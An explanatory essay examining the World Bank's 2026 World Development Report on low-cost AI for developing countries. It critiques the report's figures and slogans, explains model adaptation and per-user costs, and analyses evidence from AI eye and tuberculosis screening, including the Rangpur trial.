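# The World Bank's 2026 case for low-cost AI in the clinics, schools and courts of developing countries

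## What the World Bank recommended in August 2026

The World Bank lends to and advises the governments of low- and middle-income countries. Almost every year since 1978, its staff have published a World Development Report, a book-length study of one subject in economic development. *World Development Report 2026: The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (the WDR from here on) came out on 4 August 2026. It argues that artificial intelligence (AI) can help poorer countries get around their shortage of doctors, teachers and other trained people, that these countries can benefit without building AI of their own, and that their governments should start now.

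Gaurav Nayyar directed the team that wrote the WDR. The economists Susan Athey of Stanford and Ufuk Akcigit of the University of Chicago were the academic leads, Akcigit until the end of June 2026. Indermit Gill, the Bank's chief economist, gave overall guidance and signed the foreword. The World Bank notes that the findings do not necessarily reflect the views of its Executive Directors or the governments they represent, so the WDR is staff advice and does not bind the Bank's lending.

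The recommendations concern 6.8 billion people, according to the Overview, the long summary that opens the WDR. The World Bank's catalogue page gives 5.6 billion for the same group of countries, which is probably a slip in the abstract. Nayyar's team places more than 80 per cent of the world's population in developing countries, and Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Bank Calls on Developing Countries to Embrace AI for Better Governance* equates 6.8 billion with 83 per cent, whereas 5.6 billion would be about 68 per cent. The lower figure is not a later correction, since the South African site Polity carried the abstract with that figure on 6 August, two days after the launch. A change in China's status cannot explain the gap either, because Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Mapped* (2026) still lists China as an upper-middle-income country.

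### Kinds of AI and kinds of use

Predictive AI uses data to forecast an outcome or assign a score or label. It might estimate the risk that a borrower will default, or flag an X-ray that suggests tuberculosis. Generative AI produces text, images, audio or code, usually in answer to a request. Most of it, including chatbots such as ChatGPT, uses large language models, which developers train on very large amounts of text. An evaluator can count the cases a predictive tool missed because its answers are of a fixed kind. A chatbot is harder to test because it can answer the same question in many ways, and its maker may change the underlying model from one month to the next.

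The World Bank team also sorts tools by who uses them. Front-end AI goes to large numbers of nurses, teachers, pupils or citizens, and its cost grows with each user. Back-end AI stays with a small team inside government that forecasts, allocates or monitors, and most of its cost comes at the start. The two distinctions cut across each other:

| | Predictive AI | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Front end | Flagging suspicious chest X-rays in a clinic | Drafting lesson plans for a teacher |
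| Back end | Matching court cases to mediators; choosing which municipalities to audit | Turning scanned paper records into usable data |

The team used a language model to sort about 6.1 million government procurement contracts and found that 88.7 per cent of the AI systems in them served internal functions. The share was about the same, 90 per cent, in low- and lower-middle-income countries. Only 7.6 per cent of the systems used generative AI. The contracts don't cover some uses, such as a teacher opening a free chatbot on a phone.

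The WDR's policy framework has three steps. Countries adopt AI when they use existing tools, adapt it when they fit those tools to local languages, laws and data, and advance it when they build frontier systems themselves. The team thinks the third step is unrealistic for most countries in the near future and expects the largest benefits from the second. All three steps depend on electricity, internet access, data, skills and capable institutions, which the team calls complements.

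In a randomised trial, researchers assign people, clinics, schools or days to the tool or to a comparison group by chance, so that they can attribute any later difference to the tool rather than, say, to keener schools having volunteered. An effect size is that difference in standard deviations, which measure how widely an outcome such as test scores spreads around its average. The World Bank team puts the average effect of AI tutoring at 0.12 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, that moves a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. The team also converts the same effect into 0.56 years of schooling, which sounds much larger because a year of ordinary schooling in low- and middle-income countries adds only about 0.2 standard deviations.

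### The argument for starting now

The case in the WDR comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Developing countries have too few trained professionals, and training more takes a long time.
2. AI can supply part of the judgement that people now seek from these professionals.
3. Adapting AI that others have built costs far less than building it.
4. Therefore governments should start now.

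Premise 1 is the best supported. Sub-Saharan Africa had 2.9 physicians per 10,000 people in 2019, against a world average of 16.7. Primary schools in low-income countries have about 40 pupils per teacher, compared with about 15 in high-income countries. The World Bank team takes 100 radiologists, the doctors who read medical images, per million people as the minimum for adequate coverage, and the world average is 44. High-income countries have 104 per million, upper-middle-income countries 72, lower-middle-income countries 14, and low-income countries about 1, or 910 in total. Training a physician takes almost a decade, and a government that starts expanding its professional workforce today will wait a generation for the full result. The Overview has no comparable count of judges, and its argument about courts relies on a backlog of cases in Kenya.

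The reasoning behind premise 2 considers individual tasks rather than whole jobs. Earlier software followed rules written by programmers, which suited routine work. Nobody can write rules for every blurry photograph of a diseased leaf or every combination of symptoms in a sick child, but a system that learns patterns from examples can often make a usable guess. The team describes several ways this could relieve a shortage of workers. AI may take over the part of a job that needs the most expertise, so that people with less training can do the rest. It may let a task move to a neighbouring occupation, usually called task shifting, as when a nurse screens images that once went to a specialist. It may also save existing workers time.

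The team adds an idea from development economics, "weak links", which holds that a technology brings its largest gains where the resource it augments is scarcest. This is plausible, but it can also count against the premise. If a clinic gets a fast reading of an X-ray but has no drugs to treat the disease, the drugs become the weak link and the patient is no better off. The team makes a similar concession in chapter 5, on public services, warning that wider access at one level could cause bottlenecks further along.

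Premise 3 is true as a comparison. Five American companies expect to spend about $775 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, more than the annual output of many developing countries. A local developer can instead download an open model and build on it, or use what the World Bank team calls small AI, which can run offline on a phone. But adoption can cost far less than $775 billion and still be expensive. Gill writes in the foreword that the benefits cost little to reap, yet in chapter 5 the team names the high cost of adoption as one of two main barriers to front-end AI, along with uncertainty about whether the tools work.

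The conclusion's call to "start now" can mean two things. Gill urges haste because AI spreads faster than earlier technologies. Steam engines took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20, while middle-income countries made up half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. Use is still limited in low-income countries, where 0.7 per cent of internet users had taken up ChatGPT by April 2025, compared with nearly 25 per cent in high-income countries. Nayyar put the point differently on launch day, telling Fitzgerald in *World Bank warns developing countries have narrow window to embrace AI* that countries acting now could lay foundations that would help them benefit "down the road".

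There is a strong case for starting with electricity, internet access and literacy, which are useful whichever AI tools turn out to work, and a weaker one for buying tools immediately. The World Bank team warns that governments that move ahead without evidence may end up with systems that are ineffective or badly matched to their needs.

The World Bank recommended that governments act as enablers, users and regulators of AI. As enablers, they should first extend electricity, connectivity and basic education, then computing capacity, local-language data and technical skills. As users, they should digitise their records, train staff, and test tools before expanding them. As regulators, they should start with the industry's voluntary standards and existing laws, and write new rules where those fall short. More than 80 countries had published a national AI strategy by June 2026, but Rwanda was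 the only one of the 25 low-income countries to have done so.

### Press release, foreword and chapters

Most people probably learned of the WDR through its press release, in which the World Bank (2026) quoted Gill on "small, low-cost AI tools". Gill said developing economies can bring better medical care, education, judicial services and farm advice within reach of millions by adapting these tools to local conditions. The words "predictive" and "back-end" do not appear in the release.

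The foreword, which Gill also wrote, recommends extending the same four services by preferring "predictive AI in back-end functions instead of generative AI at the frontline". This differs from the press release, which brings to mind a nurse or a pupil with a phone. The foreword's advice suggests a few analysts in a ministry or a court registry, running software that no patient or pupil will ever use. Such software may well improve a service indirectly, by helping to send money, inspectors or mediators where they are more useful. But two of the successes Gill cites in the foreword, eye screening in Bangladesh and mathematics tutoring by text message in Ghana, are front-end tools and so don't fit this advice.

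Chapter 5 presents a third, more careful position. The World Bank team considers back-end AI more feasible for governments in the near term, which agrees with the foreword, but it also finds strong support for using some front-end tools at scale, namely AI tutoring, personalised information for citizens, and medical imaging. It considers language models in frontline health care "not yet a priority". Gill's contrast between predictive back-end tools and generative frontline ones therefore leaves out predictive AI at the front end (the top left box of the table above), which includes screening X-rays and eye photographs. The World Bank likewise attributes the gains already visible in public services largely to predictive AI on its summary page, without confining them to the back end.

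The texts also differ on the evidence. Gill calls the effects on public services so far "impressive". The Overview reports that thousands of applications exist and that pilots are yielding a range of benefits, but that definitive evidence of AI improving service delivery at scale is hard to find. In health care, a review for the WDR found only 17 studies that measured effects on patients, quality of care or efficiency in low-resource settings. The two views are compatible, since a trial in a few clinics may be impressive even if nobody has yet shown the same result across a national health system. A finance minister deciding on a national programme needs evidence at that larger scale. The World Bank is slightly cautious in the press release too, writing that many pilots are under way and that the bigger challenge is knowing which of them deliver results.

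Where these texts conflict, the Overview and chapters deserve more weight than the foreword, partly because they include references and partly because the foreword's numbers are less reliable. In the foreword, Gill puts the share of jobs open to automation at less than a tenth in developing economies and more than a third in high-income ones. The Overview's figures are 4.5 and 14.2 per cent. There are also errors in the press coverage. The team estimates that AI could complement 16.2 per cent of jobs in developing countries, but Fitzgerald reported this as a 16.2 per cent rise in productivity.

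### "In a decade what might otherwise take a century"

The most widely repeated phrase from the launch is that AI could do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, and its wording gets stronger in later versions. The foreword applies it to costly medical, legal, educational and agricultural services, which AI, used well, "could help extend" to billions of people. In the press release, the World Bank applies it to whatever developing countries might want to do, on the condition that governments act swiftly to close gaps in power, connectivity, skills and institutions. Two headings in the Overview use the phrase, one of them with "can" instead of "could". The World Bank's summary page repeats the "can" version under an instruction to be optimistic, with no condition in the heading.

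No calculation supports the claim. The text under the Overview's two headings describes the shortage of experts and ways AI might relieve it, and the notes cite studies of particular occupations and tools. Neither passage gives the rate at which services expand now or would expand with AI. The closest support is the remark that building expertise through education and training can take generations, but this doesn't establish the figure of a century.

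Sub-Saharan Africa would have to multiply its physicians per person by about 5.8 to reach the 2019 world average. This would take roughly a century at a growth rate of 1.8 per cent a year, or a decade at 19 per cent. A century is therefore not an absurd guess for how long it would take to train enough doctors. A decade is harder to justify because AI does not produce doctors, so the calculation would have to include how much of a doctor's work AI replaces and how well.

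The World Bank team's one published estimate of how much AI could speed up development in general is far more modest than the slogan. In the most optimistic scenario, AI raises potential growth in developing countries from 4.1 to 4.9 per cent a year during the 2020s. At those rates, a decade with AI achieves what would otherwise take about twelve years. (In advanced economies, the same scenario raises growth from 1.2 to 3.6 per cent, so a decade achieves what would otherwise take about thirty years.) National output is a crude proxy for access to a clinic or a court, and services could improve much faster than incomes, but that would need a separate estimate, which the slogan does not come with.

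## How the tools are made cheap and fitted to local conditions

The claim that adapting AI costs far less than building it relies heavily on what the World Bank team calls small AI. In the technology industry, "small" refers to the number of parameters, the internal values that store what a model has learned from data. The most advanced models may have hundreds of billions, while a small language model has a few billion. "Small" can also refer to the task. A program that only recognises diseased leaves is small in scope, and it usually needs few parameters too because it just picks a label from a short list.

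The team also counts some tools that are small in neither sense. A model can stay large, in a distant data centre, and still qualify if people reach it from a basic phone by voice call or text message. This is broader than the definition in the World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026), a brief from April, which describes small AI as affordable solutions that "run on everyday devices". The broader term describes the user's circumstances more than the software. The team's five main examples cover the whole range:

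| Tool | What it does | Where the model runs | How people reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuru | Diagnoses crop disease from a photo of a leaf | On the phone | Offline |
| Cough Against TB | Screens for tuberculosis from the sound of a cough | On the phone | Offline |
| PROMPTS | Answers mothers' questions in Swahili | On its own server | Text message |
| Rori | Tutors pupils in mathematics | Large model in the cloud | Text message |
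| Ask Viamo Anything | Answers spoken questions | Large model in the cloud | Voice call |

In the World Bank's press release *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), Gill says developing countries "do not need large models or big data centers". Two of the five tools do use these, but the statement is true if it means that countries don't need to own them.

The size of a language model largely determines where it can run. Developers commonly store each parameter in two bytes, so a model with 10 billion parameters needs 20 gigabytes of memory, roughly the most that the World Bank team thinks a phone or laptop can handle. Models with up to 100 billion parameters need a server, which can work over a local network without internet access. Larger ones need a data centre and a constant internet connection.

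Twenty gigabytes is far more memory than a cheap phone has, but capable models are shrinking. In 2022 the smallest model about as capable as the first ChatGPT had 540 billion parameters. By 2024 a model with 3.8 billion was about as capable. The smaller model would take up 7.6 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, or about 1.9 if developers store each parameter in half a byte and accept some loss of accuracy.

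A small model can outperform a much larger one at a single task, as researchers found when they trained one to flag hate speech on Nigerian Twitter. Nuru was more accurate than agricultural extension officers at diagnosing diseased leaves. The evidence for Cough Against TB is weaker. The team reports, citing the developer's own web page, that the tool flagged nine in ten people who had tuberculosis, but doesn't say how many healthy people it flagged by mistake. Without that figure, readers can't judge how well it distinguishes people who have the disease from those who don't.

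### A spoken question from a basic phone

Ask Viamo Anything serves people who have no internet access or smartphone, or who cannot read. They dial a local number, ask a question aloud and hear an answer. A voice service of this kind typically works as follows:

1. The caller's voice travels over the ordinary telephone network to a server. The phone needs no internet connection because the server has one.
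2. Speech recognition software turns the sound into text.
3. The server sends the text to a language model, sometimes with passages from local documents.
4. The model generates a written answer.
5. Speech synthesis software reads the answer aloud to the caller.

The audio may be unusable. Researchers in Rwanda who recorded medical consultations in the background found nearly a quarter of the recordings inaudible or incomplete. Speaking directly into a phone should produce clearer audio, but the caller may still be in a noisy market on a poor line.

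Even when the sound is clear, the software may not understand the caller's language. The World Bank team reports that ChatGPT recognises only 10 to 20 per cent of sentences written in Hausa, which 94 million people in Nigeria speak. Speech is probably harder, because callers have different accents and mix languages. The team also notes that the latest models do increasingly well in languages such as Mali's 13 official ones, so the Hausa figure may already be too low.

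Even when the transcript is perfect, the language model can fail. Across tests of language understanding, mathematics and general knowledge, models were on average about 45 percentage points less accurate in 16 African languages than in English and French. Dialects also reduce accuracy. Few people speak formal Arabic on the phone, and when a researcher replaced one key word in formal Arabic sentences with its Egyptian equivalent, one leading model's accuracy fell from 94 to about 65 per cent and another's from 90 to about 55.

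Errors also accumulate. If speech recognition, the language model and speech synthesis each handled 90 per cent of questions correctly (an invented figure) and their failures were independent, only about 73 per cent of callers (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) would get a good answer. The other 27 per cent might have no way of knowing, since callers cannot see the transcript and a wrong answer sounds as fluent as a right one. Reading the question back before answering it would catch some of these errors but would make the call longer.

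Some evidence suggests that people find the service worth using. In Botswana, Pakistan and Zambia, callers typically began with a single exchange on one or two topics. After using the service five to ten times, they had about five exchanges on three to five topics. The team reads this as a sign of growing trust. But people who got poor answers presumably stopped calling, so the experienced callers are partly those whom the service suited from the start. Longer conversations also aren't evidence that the answers were correct.

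### Ways to adapt a model

Models do badly in Hausa because developers train them on existing digital text, much of which is in English. English accounts for about 43 per cent of the pages in Common Crawl, a large archive of the web, and for more than 60 per cent of the training data sets on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. The number of speakers matters much less than the amount of digitised text. Catalan, Finnish and Swedish have plenty of it, while Hausa, Swahili and Zulu do not.

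The cheapest remedy is to connect the model to local documents without changing the model itself, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. Software first divides the documents into passages and indexes them. When a user asks a question, the software finds the most relevant passages and sends them to the model along with the question, so the model can use them in its answer. The government of Buenos Aires did this with Boti, its WhatsApp chatbot, to help residents navigate more than 1,300 official procedures. An agency can update such a system by replacing a document. But the method works only if the documents exist and the model can already process the user's language.

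Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on a smaller, specialised set of data. Developers can save computing power by training only a small part of the model. In one common technique, low-rank adaptation, they freeze the original parameters and, for each large matrix in the model, train two thin matrices whose product they add to it. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million entries. If the thin matrices have rank 8, developers train only 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers instead, or 0.4 per cent as many.

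In distillation, developers train a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", and they can choose outputs that suit a region. Some critics object that distillation appropriates another company's work. Continued pretraining uses much more data than fine-tuning and is meant to teach the model something new, such as a language it barely covers. A Latin American consortium used this method to build Latam-GPT from Meta's Llama 3, with nearly 200 professionals from more than 60 institutions in 15 countries.

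Building a model from scratch is the most expensive option. India's government gave the company Sarvam AI access to more than 4,000 advanced chips for six months to build models for Indian languages. "Adapting AI" can therefore mean anything from uploading a ministry's handbook to running a project on the scale of Latam-GPT, and the low costs in the World Bank's argument apply to the smaller projects.

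### A British model in Vietnamese hospitals

Yang, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizability assessment of AI models across hospitals*, measured the effect of further training. Their model used vital signs and blood tests to estimate whether a patient arriving at hospital had COVID-19. They trained it on records from Oxford's hospitals of 114,957 visits from before the pandemic and 701 visits by patients who had tested positive. They then tested it at four British hospital groups and two hospitals in Viet Nam.

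They scored the model by the chance that it would rank a random patient with COVID-19 above a random patient without it. A perfect model scores 1 and a coin toss 0.5. Using only the measurements that the Vietnamese hospitals also recorded, models trained in Oxford scored between 0.76 and 0.82 in Britain. The scores in Viet Nam were much lower:

| | Ho Chi Minh City | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| British model, unchanged | 0.577 | 0.515 |
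| British model, trained further on Ho Chi Minh City data | 0.707 | 0.653 |
| New model, trained only on Ho Chi Minh City data | 0.664 | 0.639 |

The unchanged model was close to useless, especially in Hanoi. It wrongly flagged about 85 per cent of the patients who did not have COVID-19. Further training helped a great deal, although it used data from no more than about 730 patients at the hospital in Ho Chi Minh City. It also worked slightly better than building a new model locally, though the two approaches did about equally well when the researchers trained and tested on Hanoi data. Even the best Vietnamese scores remained below the British ones.

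The World Bank team attributes the drop to differences in the two populations' demographics and disease patterns, which explain only part of it. Yang and colleagues point out that both Vietnamese hospitals specialised in infectious diseases and took the most severe cases. Between 65 and 75 per cent of their patients had COVID-19, compared with 4 to 12 per cent in the British tests. Those without it often had another serious infection, such as bacterial pneumonia, which is harder to tell from COVID-19 than an injury is. Some of the Vietnamese records also contained implausible values, possibly because staff had mixed up units.

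The model might therefore also have done badly in a British intensive care unit full of pneumonia patients. That makes the example weaker evidence about rich and poor countries but a stronger reason to test tools locally, since a tool that works in a capital's general hospital could fail in a specialist hospital in the same city. An imported tool had a related problem in Nigeria, where it recommended far too many laboratory tests because it reflected practice in richer health systems.

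In a second test in the WDR, researchers asked four leading language models about 20 public services in each of 166 countries. Countries where English is the main official language scored 0.2 to 0.4 points higher, after the researchers adjusted for income and other measures of government readiness. The gap is statistically significant but modest on a chart whose scale runs from 6 to 10. The World Bank team suggests that the training data may explain it better than the quality of the services. A government's general digital maturity also strongly predicted its score. Some remedies are cheap. Governments can publish their procedures as ordinary web text, in local languages and at stable addresses, and avoid scanned images and pages that require a login.

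### What each user costs

The average cost of a tool is its set-up cost divided by the number of users, plus the running cost per user:

cost per user = F ÷ N + v

Here F is the set-up cost, N the number of users and v the running cost for each of them. The following figures are invented. The front-end tool costs $500,000 to set up and $6 a year per user, for support, training, messages and software. The back-end tool costs $2 million to set up and 5 cents a year for each citizen whose case it handles. (Only a few officials operate a back-end tool, so it makes more sense to count the citizens.)

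| Users | Front-end tool | Back-end tool |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $56.00 | $200.05 |
| 100,000 | $11.00 | $20.05 |
| 1,000,000 | $6.50 | $2.05 |
| 10,000,000 | $6.05 | $0.25 |

Above about 252,000 users, the back-end tool costs less per person than the front-end one. At 10 million users, the first-year cost is $60.5 million for the front-end tool and $2.5 million for the back-end tool. This difference is the main financial argument for Gill's preference for back-end functions, and it explains why a front-end pilot can be affordable when the national programme is not. The tutor that costs about five dollars per pupil and AI screening for tuberculosis are both front-end tools, and devices and software licences add to the cost of screening.

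The comparison would be more realistic if N counted only the people who use the tool, since many who enrol will stop. It should also treat F as partly recurring, because models go out of date and need maintenance.

The same formula helps in choosing between running a model and renting one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a ministry can spend $200,000 on its own system and then 50 cents per user, or $20,000 on connecting to a commercial service and then $2 per user. Its own system costs $180,000 more at the start but saves $1.50 per user, so it is cheaper overall above 120,000 users. The World Bank team likewise recommends commercial services for light use and an organisation's own model as volume grows.

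The price of using commercial language models has fallen quickly. Companies charge by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word. By the World Bank's figures, a million tokens from a model about as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT, cost about $20 in late 2022 and $0.07 in late 2024. According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), the median price of input tokens, the text a user sends, fell from about $30 per million in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026, and the cheapest models cost $0.01.

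More capable models cost more per token than the WDR's $0.07 figure. In July 2026 OpenAI charged $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens for GPT-5.6 Luna, its budget model. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) compares Luna with GPT-5.5, the company's flagship from eleven weeks earlier. Luna did better on 9 of the 23 benchmarks that OpenAI reported for both models and worse on 14. A health or farming service can now buy a model close to a recent flagship in performance at a fifth of GPT-5.5's price.

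For most front-end tools, even Luna's price is a small part of the bill. Suppose a question with its supporting documents takes 2,000 input tokens and the answer takes 300 output tokens. At Luna's prices, the input costs 0.2 cents and the output 0.18 cents, for a total of about 0.4 cents. A three-minute call at an assumed 2 cents a minute costs 6 cents, roughly sixteen times as much. Further cuts in model prices would therefore save a voice service very little, while cheaper airtime could save it much more. Some languages cost more to process because models trained mainly on Latin scripts split many other scripts into more tokens. If a text breaks into four times as many tokens, the model's cost rises to about 1.5 cents.

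The World Bank team acknowledges that cheap access may not last. The share of notable new models that developers can download fell from 56 per cent in 2020 to about 40 per cent in 2025, and Meta, whose Llama models underlie both PROMPTS and Latam-GPT, released its Muse Spark model without a downloadable version. Countries can keep using the open models they already have, but these will fall behind newer ones, which matters much more for fraud detection than for a leaf scanner, where the effect is small.

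### Electricity, internet and phones

In 2024, 32 per cent of rural schools in Sub-Saharan Africa had no regular electricity and 68 per cent had no consistent internet access. An offline tool works without the internet, but the phone it runs on still has to be charged. In low-income countries, less than half the population has electricity and about a quarter has internet access.

Mobile coverage is a smaller obstacle than it may appear. The World Bank team reports that 3.4 billion people worldwide do not have mobile internet, but about 3.1 billion of them live within range of a signal. They stay offline for other reasons, including the cost. New phone masts alone would help the remaining 300 million. (The team's lower figure of 2.2 billion people offline counts those without internet of any kind.)

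Many more adults in developing countries own a mobile phone than a smartphone, so tools that use calls and text messages can reach more people than apps can. In a separate blog post, the World Bank recommends designing small AI for smartphones, with offline functions, because it says smartphones are usually the main digital device there. That may be true of people who are already online, but a smartphone tool leaves out everyone who has only a basic phone, including many of the poorest people.

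In Sub-Saharan Africa, 89 per cent of ten-year-olds cannot read and understand a simple text, so most of them will get little use from a text-message tutor without an adult's help. Voice calls don't require reading, but they depend on speech recognition in the languages for which developers have the least data.

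## Reading eye photographs and chest X-rays in clinics

Software that reads medical images avoids the language problem because a retina or a lung looks the same whatever language the patient speaks. Medical imaging is one of the few front-end uses of AI that the World Bank team supports at scale. The team cites the most evidence for checking eye photographs for diabetic retinopathy and chest X-rays for tuberculosis.

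Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes does to the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It is a leading cause of preventable blindness among working-age adults, and many people notice no symptoms until it is advanced. Specialists can treat it with lasers or injections into the eye. Tuberculosis is a bacterial infection, usually of the lungs. Antibiotics can cure it, yet it kills more than a million people a year, and people without symptoms can pass it on. Screening for either disease is meant to find people who would not otherwise see a doctor in time.

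### From the photograph to the treatment

At a hospital in Rangpur, Bangladesh, Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial*, tested an eye-screening system called LumineticsCore. The steps were typical of such systems:

1. A worker with brief training gives the patient drops that widen the pupils, then takes two photographs of each retina.
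2. The software checks whether the photographs are clear enough. If they aren't, the worker tries again, up to three times in all.
3. A model looks for signs of disease and turns what it finds into a score.
4. The software compares the score with a threshold. Within a minute it reports that the patient needs a specialist, that the patient should return in 12 months, or that the images are too poor to judge.
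5. Patients with signs of disease or poor images go to a specialist.
6. The specialist examines them and arranges any treatment.

Tuberculosis screening works in much the same way, except that patients with a high score give a sputum sample for a laboratory test, which confirms or rules out the disease.

The quality check in step 2 can cause trouble by rejecting many images. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand, where the software rejected more than 20 per cent of the images. In *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways*, Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues (2026) reviewed six studies of eye screening. Four of the studies reported the share of unusable images, which ranged from zero to 58.3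 per cent. The highest figure came from a Thai programme that started without eye drops and introduced them after three months. In Rangpur, where every patient in the trial had drops, the software could not judge 3.4 per cent of patients.

An unusable photograph usually means a referral, since nobody can say that the patient is healthy. If 20 per cent of patients had unusable photographs, a programme that screened 10,000 people would send 2,000 of them to a specialist for that reason alone. Using drops and taking a second photograph is a smaller burden, although drops add waiting time and blur the patient's vision for a few hours.

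### Missed cases and false alarms

A tool's sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. Both figures are needed to judge a tool, because one that flagged everyone would have a sensitivity of 100 per cent but a specificity of zero.

Even the two together don't tell a clinic how many of its referrals will be false alarms, because that also depends on how common the disease is. Suppose a tool with a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 75 per cent screens 10,000 people:

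| | 20% have the disease | 1% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 2,000 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged | 1,800 | 90 |
| Missed | 200 | 10 |
| People without the disease | 8,000 | 9,900 |
| Wrongly flagged | 2,000 | 2,475 |
| False alarms per true case found | 1.1 | 27.5 |

If p is the share of people who have the disease, the last row is

(1 − specificity) × (1 − p) ÷ (sensitivity × p)

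Both rates are realistic. The accuracy figures from Rangpur imply that about a fifth of the patients there had eye disease that needed a specialist. At tuberculosis camps in Nigeria, described below, 1.6 per cent of people screened turned out to have the disease.

When a disease is rare, even software with high specificity can produce several false alarms for each true case. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence–Based Grading of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care* (Kanagasingam, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) reports on 193 patients screened at an Australian primary care practice, two of whom had severe retinopathy. The software had a specificity of about 92 per cent. It found both cases but also flagged 15 other patients, or 7.5 false alarms per true case.

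How much a false alarm matters depends on the next step. In the tuberculosis example, 2,565 of the 10,000 people screened would need a sputum test, though only 90 of them have the disease. Software can still save money in this case because far fewer people need the test. According to the review *Artificial intelligence-assisted chest X-ray for tuberculosis case finding*, several retrospective studies found that it could cut the number of laboratory tests by more than 60 per cent while still catching over 90 per cent of cases. False alarms matter more in eye screening, because the patient may lose a day to travel and each one takes up the time of the specialist whose workload the software was supposed to reduce.

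The threshold determines the balance between false alarms and missed cases. Garg, John and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation costs and cost-effectiveness of ultraportable chest X-ray with artificial intelligence*, analysed the Nigerian camps, which used qXR, an Indian program that scores each X-ray from 0.01 to 0.99. Testing the sputum of people who scored at least 0.30 took 738 tests and found 81 cases. A threshold of 0.50 would have taken 424 tests and found 76 cases. The lower threshold needed about 63 extra tests for each extra case, and whether finding those cases justifies the extra testing depends as much on the budget as on the software.

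Products also differ from one another, and buyers rarely get to see by how much. Researchers led by the International Centre for Eye Health in London ran four commercial eye-screening systems on the same photographs of 689 people with diabetes in Tanzania, 379 of whom needed referral. The International Centre for Eye Health's *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (2026) gives the sensitivities and specificities, from which the last two columns follow:

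| System | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed, of 379 | False alarms, of 310 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ophtai | 83.9% | 79.0% | 61 | 65 |
| MONA | 89.5% | 76.8% | 40 | 72 |
| SELENA+ | 91.8% | 72.9% | 31 | 84 |
| Medios AI/Remidio | 93.7% | 70.3% | 24 | 92 |

Systems that caught more cases also raised more false alarms, so part of the difference may come from where each company set its threshold. Three of the four systems found all 93 cases of the most dangerous form of the disease, and SELENA+ missed one. The researchers had started with 26 systems, but some did not meet their criteria, and several developers declined to take part or did not reply.

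Poor photographs also affect these figures. When the researchers left out images that human graders could not read, the lowest sensitivity rose from 83.9 to 91.2 per cent. Many published results are higher for the same reason. The review *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* cites a count of nearly 31 studies that excluded unreadable images. A health ministry that sees a sensitivity of 95 per cent advertised should ask what happened to the patients whose photographs could not be read.

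Results in routine use can still be good. In the Thai field study *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, the software screened 7,651 patients and referred 31.5 per cent of them, including those with unusable images or poor vision. For sight-threatening retinopathy, its sensitivity was 91.4 per cent and its specificity 95.4 per cent, according to *Effectiveness of AI-Based Tools in Detecting Diabetic Retinopathy*. But retina specialists checked every image as a precaution, which few low-income countries could afford.

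### The trial behind the 39.5 per cent

The World Bank team writes in chapter 5 that AI screening in Bangladeshi clinics raised the number of "patients screened per day" by 39.5 per cent. The figure comes from the Rangpur trial, which Gill also counts among the successes in the foreword. The team gives the correct percentage but misdescribes what it measures.

Abramoff and colleagues randomised clinic days rather than patients. Every eligible patient had the AI examination on all 105 days. On 51 of the days, patients whom the software cleared could go home without seeing a specialist. On the other 54, staff ignored the result and everyone saw one. The researchers then counted completed visits by patients with diabetes per hour of specialist time:

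| | AI result used | AI result ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic days | 51 | 54 |
| Specialist hours | 763 | 819 |
| Patients with diabetes who saw a specialist | 858 | 920 |
| Patients who finished with the AI examination alone | 331 | 0 |
| Completed visits per specialist-hour, average | 1.59 | 1.14 |

The 39.5 per cent is the increase from 1.14 to 1.59. The software examined about the same number of patients a day in both groups, 9.7 and 9.2, so this cannot be an increase in screening. The World Bank team's wording would be more accurate if "screened" meant "seen", because the clinic completed about 37 per cent more visits a day by patients with diabetes. Completed visits per specialist-hour rose by about 21 per cent among all patients, with or without diabetes.

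Specialists saw 1.12 patients with diabetes per hour in both groups, so the entire gain comes from the 331 people who went home after the AI examination. This also helped other patients. On days when the clinic used the AI results, it saw an average of 13.6 patients with diabetes who were not eligible for AI screening, for instance because they had poor vision or known eye disease, compared with 7.8 on other days.

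The clinic scheduled 0.61 treatments for diabetic eye disease a day when it used the AI results and 0.70 when it didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The numbers are small, so the trial can't rule out a modest benefit. The 39.5 per cent figure measures how efficiently the clinic used its specialists, as the paper's title indicates, not how many people got treatment.

The software had a sensitivity of 93.9 per cent and a specificity of 84.0 per cent in Rangpur. At those rates, roughly six of the 331 people who went home would have had disease that needed a specialist. As a precaution, the researchers advised all 331 to have a general eye examination after three months instead of the usual 12. The earlier examinations would take some staff time that the trial did not count.

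The trial took place at one hospital with three specialists and a long queue of patients without appointments. This setting suited the trial, because a clinic can only turn saved time into more visits if other patients are waiting. But the findings are less relevant to district clinics with no eye specialist, which have no specialist hours to save. For those clinics, it matters more whether patients who test positive ever reach a hospital.

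Abramoff founded Digital Diagnostics, the American company that makes the software, so the trial is not independent evidence about the product. But bias is less likely because the researchers registered their main outcome in advance, and neither the specialists nor the staff who decided how many patients to admit knew which kind of day it was.

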